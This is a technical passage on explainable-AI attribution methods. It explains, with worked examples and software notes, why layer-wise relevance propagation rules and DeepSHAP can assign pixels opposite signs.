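zᵢⱼ⁺ is a single positive contribution and zⱼ⁺ is the sum of these contributions, so their ratio lies between 0 and 1. If all neurons in one layer have relevance of at least zero, so do all neurons in the layer below. The calculation starts from a single number, the logit, so no pixel can get a value of the opposite sign to the logit. Mamalakis and colleagues give this argument in a footnote. The result holds for any weights and any image, so an all-positive map doesn't show that every highlighted pixel supported the class.

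Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but if it turns a positive logit negative, the LRP-α1β0 map for that logit changes from entirely red to entirely blue.

The following table compares the rules on the two-neuron network. The composite rule here uses LRP-z for the logit and LRP-α1β0 for the hidden neurons.

| Rule | First pixel | Second pixel | Bias |
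|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-z | 6 | −2 | −1 |
| LRP-α2β1 | 12.6 | −3.6 | −6 |
| LRP-γ, with γ = 0.25 | 4.43 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| LRP-γ, with γ = 1 | 3.26 | +0.12 | −0.38 |
| Composite | 3.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| LRP-α1β0 | 2.4 | +0.6 | 0 |

The second pixel raises h₁ a little and h₂, which counts against the class, a lot. LRP-α1β0 gives h₂ no relevance, so the pixel's relevance comes only from h₁ and is positive. With an all-zero reference, the pixel's exact Shapley value is −1.5, because adding it lowers the logit from 0 to −3 when the first pixel is absent and leaves it at 3 when the first pixel is present. DeepSHAP gives −2.2. The choice of LRP rule alone can therefore make LRP positive where DeepSHAP is negative, even if both methods measure from zero. Raising γ from 0.25 to 1 also changes the sign of the pixel's relevance.

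The LRP-α1β0 formula removes negative contributions, but according to a user's report on GitHub, the Alpha1_Beta0 rule in Captum, a Python library of attribution methods, removes negative weights instead. The two are the same after a ReLU, where no input is negative, but they can differ in the first layer if pixel values can be negative. For example, with weights of 2 and 1 and pixel values of 3 and −2, the contributions are 6 and −2. The formula gives all the relevance to the first pixel, but the version in the report gives the second pixel a share of −2/4, so a few blue pixels don't rule out LRP-α1β0.

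Bommer and colleagues describe the LRP rule they used as equivalent to input×gradient, so the opposite signs in the temperature maps for 2068 are probably not explained by an LRP rule that gives relevance of only one sign.

### Arguments for and against one-sign rules

LRP-α1β0 produces much smoother maps than LRP-z. Mamalakis and colleagues used both rules to explain their network for counting atmospheric rivers. The LRP-z map was too noisy for them to draw firm conclusions, whereas the LRP-α1β0 map clearly highlighted the two wind patterns that belonged to the rivers. A smooth map without negative values may be enough if the only question is where the supporting evidence lies.

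Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured how well the rules locate objects by calculating the share of all positive relevance that fell inside a box around the object. This measure assumes that the networks mostly rely on the object itself. They supported this assumption by showing that covering the object lowered the logit more than covering the background did.

| Rule | PASCAL VOC images | ImageNet images |
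|---|---|---|
| LRP-z | 0.480 | 0.632 |
| LRP-α1β0 | 0.403 | 0.699 |
| Composite with α1β0 | 0.539 | 0.690 |
| Equal relevance everywhere | 0.322 | 0.547 |

LRP-α1β0 does better than LRP-z on ImageNet, where each image has one labelled class, but worse on PASCAL VOC, where an image may contain several. Kohlbrenner and colleagues say LRP-α1β0 does worse on PASCAL VOC because it tends to highlight every object, whichever class is being explained. They attribute LRP-z's poor result on ImageNet to the deeper network used there. The measure used for this comparison ignores negative relevance, so it can't show whether a rule identifies opposing evidence correctly.

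*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) explains why LRP-α1β0 depends so little on the class. The rule passes relevance down each layer by multiplying it by a matrix with no negative entries. The paper proves that, under fairly general conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix. A rank-one matrix maps every vector to the same pattern, up to size and sign. The last layer, which separates the classes, can therefore change little except the overall strength of the map.

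Their example is a photograph of a cat and a dog. On the image network VGG-16, the LRP-α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" are almost identical. Over 200 images, they also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. The similarity was very close to 1 for LRP-α1β0 and similar rules, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for methods that don't have this problem. LRP-z and DeepLIFT, the basis of DeepSHAP, don't have it because positive and negative relevance can mix as they pass back through the network.

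Subtracting the map for a rival class therefore helps little with LRP-α1β0, although it works for LRP-z. If two LRP-α1β0 maps have nearly the same shape, their difference mostly reflects the sizes of the two logits.

LRP-α2β1 can produce negative values, but Sixt and colleagues found that it also loses most of its dependence on the class. The composite rule only partly fixes this. On VGG-16, it let the upper layers change the strength and sign of whole regions, but not the details within them. On ResNet-50, a deeper network with a single fully connected layer, it did not solve the problem.

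Sixt and colleagues accept that this may not matter when an image has no conflicting evidence, such as a brain scan of an Alzheimer's patient, since the disease affects the whole brain. But many images do contain opposing evidence. Ancona and colleagues found that covering pixels with negative attributions raised the output of a network for handwritten digits. If a pixel is negative in a DeepSHAP map and positive in an LRP-α1β0 map, the LRP value is not evidence against the negative sign, because the rule could not have given a negative value.

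### The frames benchmark

Testing which rules get the sign right requires a task whose correct signs are known, such as the circles-and-squares task of Mamalakis and colleagues. Its images are 65 by 65 pixels, with pixels on a frame set to 1 and all others set to 0. The frames are random in number, size and position, and they never overlap.

The correct answer depends on the number of square pixels minus the number of circle pixels. Compared with a blank image, each square pixel therefore counts +1 towards "squares", each circle pixel −1, and each background pixel 0. These values describe the task, but the network might have learned something else. To keep any difference small, Mamalakis and colleagues trained the network on 450,000 images, and it classified slightly more than 99% of 50,000 test images correctly. It has three convolutional layers, each followed by max-pooling, and three fully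 connected layers, with ReLU everywhere except at the softmax output, so LRP-z is the same as input×gradient.

In one example, two squares cover 270 pixels and a circle covers 180, and the network correctly answers "squares". LRP-α1β0 gives positive values to all three frames. LRP-z and DeepSHAP both mark the squares as mostly positive and the circle as mostly negative, which matches the correct signs. In a second example, the circle covers 342 pixels and two squares cover 255. LRP-α1β0 again gives every frame positive values for "circles", the correct answer, but it gives every frame negative values for "squares", whose logit is negative.

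Mamalakis and colleagues report these approximate correlations with the correct values:

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LRP-α1β0 | 0.1–0.2 |
| LRP-z | 0.5–0.6 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.5–0.6 |
| Composite with flat rule | 0.7 |
| Composite | 0.8–0.9 |

They also compared the LRP rules and other attribution methods on many images and found the same order, with the composite rule first and LRP-α1β0 last, but they don't give the numbers.

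The loss of signs alone can explain the low correlation of LRP-α1β0. A map with +1 at every frame pixel and 0 elsewhere would mark the frames perfectly, but its correlation with the correct values would be only 0.19 in the first example and 0.14 in the second. LRP-z and DeepSHAP get most signs right, but their values vary from pixel to pixel within a frame, where the correct values are constant.

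The composite rule avoids both problems in this task. LRP-z in the fully connected layers gives each neuron at the top of the convolutional layers a positive or negative relevance, and LRP-α1β0 then passes this sign down to the pixels that activated the neuron. A blue pixel in a composite map therefore helped activate a feature that counted against the class. A pixel that suppressed such a feature gets no relevance for doing so. In the two-neuron network, LRP-z gives the first pixel +2 for suppressing h₂, but the composite rule gives it nothing for this.

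The frames probably suit the composite rule, because they are separate objects and each local feature tends to belong to only one. In a temperature field, the same pixels may contribute to both supporting and opposing features, and the benchmark doesn't show how well the rule handles this. The agreement between LRP-z and DeepSHAP also depends on how the images are encoded. When Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network to match, the LRP-z map changed considerably but the DeepSHAP map stayed about the same.

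### How to find out which rule the software applied

Neither "LRP" nor "composite" in a caption or function name identifies the rule used in each layer. For example, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes LRP-γ as a rule for the upper layers of a classifier, but some software applies it to the lower ones.

In Zennit, a Python package for LRP, the name of the composite identifies the rules. According to Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, EpsilonPlus uses LRP-ε for fully connected layers and ZPlus, which corresponds to LRP-α1β0, for convolutional layers. For the convolutional layers, EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 instead uses LRP-α2β1, and EpsilonGammaBox uses LRP-γ except in the first one, which has a special rule for pixels with a limited range. The AlphaBeta rule defaults to α = 2 and β = 1, so code that calls it without arguments doesn't produce a one-sign map. Zennit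 sets ε to 0.000001 by default, but according to its documentation, some users choose larger values for reasons other than stability. The LRP-ε rule also has an option to set chosen parameters to zero. If these include the bias, signs can change, as in the ReLU(3 − x) example.

The OpenXAI Project has built its own tools on Zennit. The class names in its *LRP* documentation, such as LRPUniformEpsilon and LRPEpsilonPlus, also show the rule.

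Captum's *LRP* page explains that the user chooses a rule for each layer, so the choice should appear in the code that prepares the network. Programs built on Captum-style rules may set them automatically. When a user simply requests LRP, SoftwareMill's *Source code for foxai.explainer.computer_vision.algorithm.lrp* assigns LRP-γ to the first half of the network's modules, LRP-ε to most of the rest and LRP-z to the last one.

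In the R package innsight, the setting rule_name specifies the LRP rule, as *Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)* documents. Layers that the user doesn't mention get the "simple" rule, which *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) defines as LRP-z with the bias in the denominator. The Julia package RelevancePropagation can print the rule next to each layer, as Julia-XAI's *Assigning LRP Rules to Layers* shows.

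If the code is not available or its settings are unclear, the following tests on the raw values can narrow down the rule. All but the first two require access to the network:

- Count the positive and negative values. If all of them have the sign of the logit, the rule is probably LRP-α1β0 or a close relative, unless someone clipped the map or took absolute values.
- Look at pixels whose input value is exactly zero. LRP-z, LRP-ε, LRP-γ and LRP-α1β0 all give them zero. Other values suggest the flat rule or another special rule in the first layer.
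- Multiply the image by the gradient of the same logit. If the result equals the LRP map, the rule is LRP-z. If it differs by the same factor at every pixel, LRP probably started from a number other than the logit or used a large ε in the last layer.
- Make a second map for a very different class. If it has almost the same pattern, the rule is probably LRP-α1β0 or LRP-α2β1.
- Set all biases to zero and run the network and LRP again. Arras and colleagues recommend this as a check of the code, because the relevances should then add up to the new logit. If they don't, look for a large ε or a programming error.
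- Run LRP-z in every layer on the original network. If a pixel that was positive is now negative, as in the DeepSHAP map, the LRP rule caused the disagreement. If it is still positive, use the LRP-z map for the remaining comparisons, because its sign has a definite meaning in terms of the slope.

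## Work out what DeepSHAP computed

A DeepSHAP value is an average over many comparisons, each between the image and one reference input from the background set. A pixel can have positive relevance in one comparison and negative relevance in another. To understand a negative value, you need to know which reference inputs went into the average and how much each counted.

### The algorithm

DeepSHAP takes its backward pass from DeepLIFT. For one image and one output of the network, the steps are:

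1. Run the network on the image and on one reference input, and store the values of all neurons in both runs.
2. Calculate a multiplier for each activation function. If neuron j has the weighted sum zⱼ for the image and zⱼʳ for the reference input, and f is its activation function, the multiplier is mⱼ = (f(zⱼ) − f(zⱼʳ)) / (zⱼ − zⱼʳ). This formula is DeepLIFT's Rescale rule.
3. Chain the multipliers backwards, starting with 1 at the output. If Mⱼ is the multiplier from neuron j to the output, then a neuron or pixel i in the layer below has Mᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × mⱼ × Mⱼ.
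4. Multiply each pixel's multiplier by the pixel's difference from the reference input, which gives (xᵢ − rᵢ) × Mᵢ.
5. Repeat these steps for every reference input in the background set and average the results.

The third step is the chain rule with the multiplier mⱼ in place of the activation function's slope. Ancona and colleagues prove that the Rescale rule is equivalent to backpropagation with this change. The multiplier is the average slope between the neuron's two sums, whereas ordinary backpropagation uses only the slope at the image.

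For a ReLU, the multiplier is 1 if the neuron is active in both runs and 0 if it is inactive in both. If the neuron is active in only one run, the multiplier lies between 0 and 1. A neuron that is inactive for the image can therefore still pass attributions down. *Not Just a Black Box* gives an example with two inputs of −1 and an all-zero reference. A ReLU has the value 2 for the reference but 0 for these inputs, and the network's output falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The gradient at these inputs is zero, so input×gradient and LRP-z assign zero to both. DeepLIFT divides the drop of 0.4 between them as −0.13 and −0.27.

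ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease, so DeepSHAP's multipliers for them are never negative. The ratio f(z)/z that LRP-z uses instead can be negative, as with the sigmoid neuron at z = −1. With z = 0 as the reference, DeepSHAP's multiplier for that neuron is (0.27 − 0.5)/(−1) = +0.23. In a network with sigmoid layers, opposite signs may therefore come from LRP's ratio, even if DeepSHAP is working normally.

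The two-neuron network from the discussion of LRP rules shows how the chaining works. It has h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₂ = ReLU(3x₂ − x₁) and the logit h₁ − h₂. For the image (2, 1) and an all-zero reference, the multipliers are:

| Neuron | Sum for the reference | Sum for the image | Change in output | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | −1 | 4 | 4 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| h₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/1 = 1 |

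The first pixel's multiplier is 2 × 0.8 × 1 + (−1) × 1 × (−1) = 2.6, and the second's is 1 × 0.8 × 1 + 3 × 1 × (−1) = −2.2. Multiplying by the pixel values gives attributions of 5.2 and −2.2, which add up to the logit of 3. LRP-z gives 6 and −2. The values differ because the bias of −1 keeps h₁ inactive for the first fifth of the way from the reference to the image, and only DeepSHAP accounts for this.

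### One unit by hand

DeepSHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation can give opposite signs even for a single unit. For example, the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) outputs 0.6 for an image with x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.9. The background set contains a black image, (0, 0), and a grey one, (0.6, 0.6).

Compared with the black image, the sum rises by 1.1, from −0.5 to 0.6, but the output rises by only 0.6. The multiplier is therefore 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. Compared with the grey image, both the sum and the output fall from 0.7 to 0.6, so the multiplier is 1.

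| Reference input | Its output | Multiplier | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.55 | 0.2 × 0.55 = +0.11 | 0.9 × 0.55 = +0.49 | 0.60 |
| Grey | 0.7 | 1 | −0.4 × 1 = −0.40 | 0.3 × 1 = +0.30 | −0.10 |
| Average | 0.35 | | −0.15 | +0.40 | 0.25 |

LRP-z gives x₁ a relevance of +0.2 and x₂ a relevance of +0.9, with −0.5 for the bias. The pixel x₁ is therefore positive in the LRP map and negative in the DeepSHAP map, although both methods use the same positive weight. In DeepSHAP, x₁ gets a positive contribution from the comparison with black, because it is brighter than black, and a larger negative contribution from the comparison with grey, because it is darker than grey. The negative contribution is larger partly because x₁ is further from grey (0.4) than from black (0.2), and partly because the ReLU unit is inactive for black, which reduces the multiplier in that comparison.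 With a multiplier of 1 in both comparisons, the average would still be negative, at −0.10.

Averaging over the reference inputs differs from using their average as a single reference. Lundberg and Lee wrote their equations with the mean input, E[x], as the reference, and noted that this approximates SHAP values if the features are independent and the network is linear. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019) later gave a theoretical justification for using a whole background distribution as the reference, and current software averages over the background samples.

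In the example, using only the mean image (0.3, 0.3) as the reference gives −0.10 and +0.60, which add up to 0.5 instead of 0.25. This choice can also change the sign. If x₁ is 0.35 instead of 0.2, its relevance is +0.05 with the mean image but −0.02 with the average over black and grey. A report that describes its reference as "the mean of the training data" should state which of the two calculations was used.

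### Why the totals differ

DeepSHAP attributions add up to the output for the image minus the average output over the background set, which is 0.6 − 0.35 = 0.25 in the example. The total is exact because each layer passes down all of the change it receives. In a linear layer, the bias is the same for the image and the background, so it cancels out, and the change in a neuron's sum equals the sum of the weighted changes in its inputs. In an activation function, the multiplier times the change in the sum equals the change in the output by definition.

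LRP-z has a different total. It explains the whole output, but part of the relevance goes to the biases, so the pixels add up to the output minus the biases' share. In the example, they add up to 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1. Subtracting one total from the other gives

LRP-z total − DeepSHAP total = average output over the background set − share of the biases.

Here this number is 0.35 + 0.5 = 0.85, which equals 1.1 − 0.25. If it is large, the LRP map will look redder overall, but you can't infer anything about a particular pixel from the difference.

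As with a single reference input, an output below the background average means at least one DeepSHAP value must be negative. For the same unit and background set, the image (0.1, 0.6) gives an output of 0.2, so the attributions must add up to 0.2 − 0.35 = −0.15. DeepSHAP gives −0.24 and +0.09, while LRP-z gives +0.1 and +0.6. Completeness doesn't determine which pixel gets the negative value. DeepSHAP can also give negative values when the output is above the average, as it did for the image (0.2, 0.9).

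If you explain every image in the background set against that same set, the DeepSHAP totals average exactly zero, so some maps must have a negative total unless every image has the same output. A map for a class that the network rejects will often be mostly blue, since the logit of that class tends to be below its average over the background set.

Adding a constant to the logit changes neither map. In DeepSHAP, the constant cancels out between the image and the references, and LRP-z assigns it to the biases.

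Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models can give the wrong total when checked by hand. It gives each feature an attribution equal to its weight times its difference from its mean, and adds these attributions to a starting value, the bias b. They sum to the model's output only if the starting value is the average output, which is b plus the sum of each feature's weight times its mean. The average output equals b when every feature has a mean of zero, as in standardised data.

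### When the two methods must agree

DeepSHAP and LRP-z give identical values if the network has no biases and only ReLU between its linear layers, and the only reference input is all zeros. Integrated gradients also gives these values under the same conditions. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the image, then multiplies the average by the image minus the reference.

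In a network without biases, an all-zero reference input gives every neuron in the first layer a sum of zero. ReLU(0) is zero, so the next layer also receives only zeros, and so on to the output. Every reference sum zⱼʳ is zero, so the multiplier becomes f(zⱼ)/zⱼ. For a ReLU, this is 1 if the neuron is active for the image and 0 if it isn't, which is also its slope. Chaining these multipliers gives the ordinary gradient of the output. Multiplying that by xᵢ − 0 gives input×gradient, which equals LRP-z in a ReLU network without biases.

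Integrated gradients averages the slope along the line to the image. Without biases, every sum at a fraction t of the way along the line is t times its value for the image, so it has the same sign and no neuron switches on or off. The slope is therefore constant along the line, and its average equals the slope at the image.

In the two-neuron network, removing the bias of −1 raises h₁ from 4 to 5 and the logit from 3 to 4. All three methods then give the pixels relevance values of 6 and −2.

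Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that LRP and DeepLIFT agree for any activation function that passes through the origin, such as tanh, if there are no biases and the reference is zero. With tanh, however, they no longer agree with input×gradient. The ReLU result also extends to max-pooling after a ReLU layer, because no pooled value can then be below its reference value of zero.

If DeepSHAP and LRP give different results for the same output, the cause must therefore be a nonzero reference, biases, other types of layers, another LRP rule or a programming error. Batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales the values inside a network, counts as a source of biases because it adds constants.

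Biases alone can make DeepSHAP and LRP-z give a pixel opposite signs. For example, a network with one input pixel x and the logit ReLU(3x − 2) − ReLU(2x) + 3 has a logit of 3 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1. When the pixel's value is 1, DeepSHAP with a zero reference therefore gives it −1. The slope at x = 1 is 3 − 2 = +1, so LRP-z gives it +1.

This narrows down the causes in the temperature maps for 2068, where Bommer and colleagues measured relevance from a baseline of zero with both methods. If both methods also explained the same output, the opposite signs must come from biases, layers other than ReLU or the software.

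The result also provides a test of the code, which takes three runs of both methods on the same logit:

- Set all biases to zero, including the constants in batch normalisation, and use an all-zero reference. For a ReLU network, the maps should be identical apart from rounding. If they aren't, one of the programs handles a layer differently.
- Restore the biases but keep the zero reference. If the pixel now has opposite signs, the biases are responsible.
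- Restore the original background set. If the signs differ only in this run, the choice of reference is the likely cause.

### What the software does

The DeepExplainer class in the Python library SHAP computes DeepSHAP. It has no default background set, so the user has to supply one. The documentation recommends 100 or 1,000 random samples instead of the whole training set, because the running time grows in proportion to the number of samples. The error of the estimated averages shrinks roughly with the square root of that number.

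When a pixel's average attribution is close to zero, its sign can depend on which reference inputs were sampled. Suppose a pixel's attributions against single reference inputs have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average over 100 of them is −0.02. The standard error is 0.5/√100 = 0.05, so another random sample of 100 could easily give a positive average. With 1,000 samples, the standard error is still 0.016. Running the explainer separately with each half of the background set shows which signs are stable.

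By default, DeepExplainer explains every output of the model. Before version 0.45.0, it returned a list for models with several outputs, so index 3 selected the fourth class. For models with one input, it now returns a single array with the class on the last axis, so the same index selects the fourth image. Plotting code written for older versions can therefore show the wrong values.

Captum has two classes for the same calculation. DeepLift uses one reference input, which is zero unless the user sets another. DeepLiftShap averages over several reference inputs and requires at least two. Both have the option multiply_by_inputs on by default. Switching it off skips the fourth step of the algorithm, so the map shows multipliers instead of attributions. In the worked example, the map's value for x₁ would then be (0.55 + 1)/2 = +0.77 instead of −0.15.

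*deep_tf.py*, an older copy of SHAP's TensorFlow code on GitHub, follows the algorithm closely. It runs copies of the image alongside the background samples and replaces the slope of each activation function with the multiplier. It then multiplies the results by the differences between the image and the background samples, and averages over the samples. If a neuron's two sums differ by less than 0.000001, the division becomes unstable, so the code uses the ordinary slope instead. Captum does the same below a much smaller threshold, and *DeepCSHAP* (Eilers and Jiang, 2024) extends this safeguard to networks that use complex numbers.

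DeepLIFT has two rules for activation functions, Rescale and RevealCancel. RevealCancel treats positive and negative changes separately, but neither the older SHAP code nor Captum's current code includes it, so Rescale is the rule to check for DeepSHAP maps from either program.

Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule alone loses completeness when a network multiplies activations together, as the gates in some recurrent networks do. SHAP and Captum therefore split the change in a product between its two factors. Each factor's multiplier is the average of the other factor's values in the two runs.

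#### Max-pooling

For max-pooling, both programs compare the maximum for the image with the maximum for the reference input, and assign the whole change to the neuron that produced the larger one.

Suppose a pooling window covers two neurons, with values 1 and 4 for the image and 5 and 2 for the reference. The maximum falls from 5 to 4. If the pooled value goes straight to the output, the methods give these values:

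| Method | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-z | 0 | +4 |
| DeepLIFT's 2016 rule | 0 | −1 |
| SHAP and Captum code | −1 | 0 |
| Exact Shapley values | −2 | +1 |

LRP-z uses only the image, where the second neuron has the maximum. In the SHAP and Captum code, the first neuron gets a negative value because its drop from 5 to 1 lowered the maximum. The two maps may then differ in which places they highlight, as well as in sign. The 2016 rule from *Not Just a Black Box* gives the second neuron a negative value even though it rose from 2 to 4.

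According to its PyPI description, SHAP uses Shapley equations for components such as max and softmax. Lundberg and Lee also give a fast way to compute the exact Shapley values of a maximum. But the max-pooling code in *deep_tf.py* doesn't produce these values in this example. Every row of the table except LRP-z adds up to −1, so a completeness check can't distinguish between those rows.

#### Unsupported layers

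If the software has no rule for an operation, it uses the ordinary slope, as if the operation were linear. This is correct for layers that only rearrange values but wrong for nonlinear ones. In a forum post, *Problem with Shap Deep Explainer in fastai model*, a user reports that SHAP printed the warning "unrecognized nn.Module" for two layers, Flatten and AdaptiveMaxPool2d. The ordinary slope is correct for Flatten, which only turns a grid of values into a list. AdaptiveMaxPool2d is nonlinear because it selects maxima, so its warning is worth investigating. SHAP added support for Flatten in version 0.49.0, according to the release files on SourceForge (2025).

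If the software took the slope at the image for an unsupported ReLU, as Captum does, the ReLU in the worked example would have a multiplier of 1 against both reference inputs. The attributions would be −0.10 and +0.60, which add up to 0.5 instead of the required 0.25. The completeness error is the difference between these totals, 0.25.

SHAP checks this error by default, and in *deep_tf.py* the program stops if the error reaches 0.01. The limit is the same for logits and probabilities, so a probability map whose values should add up to 0.02 could be wrong by almost half and still pass. Users can also switch the check off with check_additivity=False. One GitHub project's developers did this in their tests to get around a reported SHAP bug, and noted that the values might then be inaccurate. An April 2024 report on SHAP's GitHub *Issues* page also describes DeepExplainer values that don't add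 up to the model's output.

Captum returns the completeness error only on request, so a large error can go unnoticed. *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for the genomics package tangermeme, explains an output of BPNet, a network that predicts where a protein binds to DNA. The output includes a custom nonlinear layer. The completeness errors were between 0.66 and 1.40, and Captum gave no warning. Adding a rule for the layer reduced the errors to below 0.000001.

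The faulty maps looked plausible. They highlighted a short DNA pattern that the protein binds only weakly, but this pattern disappeared from the corrected map. The network's predicted binding profile also showed no clear peak there, which supports the corrected map. Captum's code now has rules for many operations outside standard layers, including products, exponentials and softmax, but it still uses the ordinary slope for any operation it doesn't recognise.

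According to the tutorial, errors that are regularly above 0.01 point to a missing rule, while rounding usually causes errors of 0.001 or less. GPUs round more coarsely than CPUs, so a doubtful case is worth repeating on a CPU or with double precision, which will shrink the error if it comes from rounding. Captum's reported error is misleading if the user supplies a custom function for the final scores, because Captum applies that function first. In the tutorial, Captum reported errors of 2 to 4 for attributions that were correct.

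The completeness error can be small even when the background set is unsuitable. Suppose the image contains standardised temperatures around 0, but the background set accidentally contains raw temperatures around 288 kelvin. Every pixel would then be far below its reference value, so every attribution would have the opposite sign to its multiplier, but the attributions would still add up to the correct total.

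### What to record

- **Background set:** Save the reference inputs themselves, or the selection method and random seed. If a function generates new references for each image, save the function.
- **Size:** Give the number of reference inputs that the software actually used. SHAP's *Release notes* for version 0.52.0 (May 2026) mention a new log message for cases in which the library uses only a sample of the background data. Also note whether the program averaged over the references or used their mean as a single one.
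- **Preprocessing:** Confirm that the image and the references went through the same steps, and note what a value of zero means after them.
- **Explained output:** Besides the class and the type of output, record the software version and the average output over the background set.
- **Completeness error:** Report its size next to the total that the attributions should reach, along with any warnings about unrecognised layers.

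## Compare the reference inputs

The reference input is the most likely cause of the opposite signs if both maps explain the same logit, LRP-z gives the pixel positive relevance, and DeepSHAP's completeness error is small. Even in a linear model, where both methods are exact, a pixel's relevance can be positive when measured from zero and negative when measured from the background set.

### A linear model

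Take a network without hidden layers whose logit is f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b. LRP-z gives pixel i a relevance of wᵢxᵢ. For the Shapley value, absent pixels take their values from a reference input r. Adding pixel i to a subset changes the pixel from rᵢ to xᵢ, and the logit by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), whichever other pixels are present. The average over all subsets is therefore also wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). Averaging over a background set with mean μ then gives:

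- LRP-z: wᵢxᵢ
- SHAP: wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

DeepSHAP gives the exact SHAP values here, because there are no activation functions between the pixels and the logit.

For example, suppose the logit is f = 2a + b, the image has a = 0.3 and b = 0.9, and both pixels have a mean of 0.5 in the background set.

| Pixel | LRP-z | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 × 0.3 = +0.6 | 2 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.4 |
| b | 1 × 0.9 = +0.9 | 1 × (0.9 − 0.5) = +0.4 |
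| Total | 1.5 | 0 |

The SHAP values add up to zero because the logit is 1.5 for the image and also averages 1.5 over the background set.

Pixel a has a positive weight, so its brightness adds 0.6 to the logit. In a typical image, the same pixel would add 1.0, so its SHAP value is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. The pixel supports the class, but less than it does in a typical image.

Neither the negative DeepSHAP value nor the positive layer-wise relevance propagation value is wrong. *Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) describes both as cases of wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), with different values of the reference input r.

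The LRP-z value minus the SHAP value is wᵢμᵢ, which doesn't depend on the image. If you have maps for many images, you can subtract one method's map from the other's for each image. If the differences all look much the same, the reference is probably responsible. In a deep network the slopes vary between images, so the differences will match only roughly.

Lundberg and Lee state the SHAP formula for independent features, but neighbouring pixels are rarely independent. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) shows how dependence changes the calculation under the conditional approach, which fills in absent pixels with values consistent with the present ones. If a and b are normally distributed with equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, the SHAP value for a becomes −0.65 instead of −0.4. DeepSHAP uses the marginal approach, so correlations don't affect its result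 for a linear model.

### When the signs differ

The next table covers every position of a pixel's value relative to zero and its mean, for weights of +2 and −2.

| Pixel value | Example | LRP-z, weight +2 | SHAP, weight +2 | LRP-z, weight −2 | SHAP, weight −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero and above the mean | 0.8, mean 0.5 | +1.6 | +0.6 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| Above zero but below the mean | 0.3, mean 0.5 | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
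| Below zero but above the mean | −0.3, mean −0.5 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Below zero and below the mean | −0.8, mean −0.5 | −1.6 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +0.6 |

The signs differ exactly when the input value lies between zero and the mean. In half of those cases, SHAP gives the positive value. For example, a dim pixel with a negative weight lowers the class score, but by less than a typical pixel would, so LRP-z gives −0.6 and SHAP gives +0.4.

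If a pixel's values are always positive and spread evenly around their mean, half of all images have a value below the mean. In a linear model, DeepSHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation give that pixel relevance of opposite signs in those images.

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) simulates data with a similar feature, which has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 and adds its own value to the outcome. If the network learns this perfectly, LRP-z assigns the feature its value, and DeepSHAP assigns it that value minus the mean of 2. The signs differ when the value is between 0 and 2, which happens in 48% of the data. Another feature in the simulation has a mean of zero, so the two methods should agree on it almost everywhere.

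Koenen and Wright conclude that disagreement between attribution methods is "mainly caused by different baselines". Their main evidence comes from simulations in which they correlated each feature's attributions with its true effects over 1,000 test cases. Most methods had similarly high correlations when the data were standardised. But correlation ignores constant shifts, so for the feature with a mean of 2, LRP-z and DeepSHAP would have a correlation of 1 and still differ in sign almost half the time. The simulations also used only fully connected networks and had no correlated features or interactions, so the conclusion may not hold to the same degree for images.

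### How preprocessing changes the sign of LRP

The sign of LRP-z depends on which brightness the software stores as zero. Subtracting the mean of 0.5 from both pixels changes pixel a to −0.2 and pixel b to 0.4. The network 2a + b + 1.5 makes the same predictions from these new values as 2a + b made from the old ones. Pixel a is now below zero, so LRP-z gives it −0.4, the same value as SHAP.

| Encoding | Zero stands for | LRP-z for a | LRP-z for b | Share of the bias |
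|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | black | +0.6 | +0.9 | 0 |
| Mean subtracted | the mean | −0.4 | +0.4 | 1.5 |
| −1 to 0 | white | −1.4 | −0.1 | 3 |

The SHAP values are −0.4 and +0.4 in all three encodings if the background images go through the same preprocessing, because any shift then cancels in xᵢ − μᵢ.

Units of measurement have the same effect. For example, suppose a polar grid point has a mean of −13 °C, a value of −10 °C in the year being explained, and a weight of 0.1 per degree. LRP-z gives it +26.3 if the map is in kelvin, −1.0 if it is in degrees Celsius, and +0.3 if it shows the deviation from the mean. SHAP gives +0.3 in all three cases.

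When inputs are normalized, only the shift affects the relevance values. Dividing all inputs by 255 or by their standard deviation makes the equivalent weights larger by the same factor, so the products of inputs and weights stay the same. Koenen and Wright compared z-scores, which subtract the mean, with scaling by the largest absolute value, which leaves zero unchanged. For nonlinear effects, methods with a zero reference did worse with maximum-absolute scaling or no scaling than with z-scores. Using the mean as the reference corrected this for methods that let the user choose the reference.

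The two references may still differ after the data are standardised, depending on which mean was subtracted. In their atmospheric-river study, Mamalakis and colleagues standardised each channel with a single mean for all pixels and samples. A standardised water vapour value of zero is therefore the average over the whole dataset, and a humid tropical location is usually well above it. On a dry day, that location can be above zero but below its own mean, so the signs differ again.

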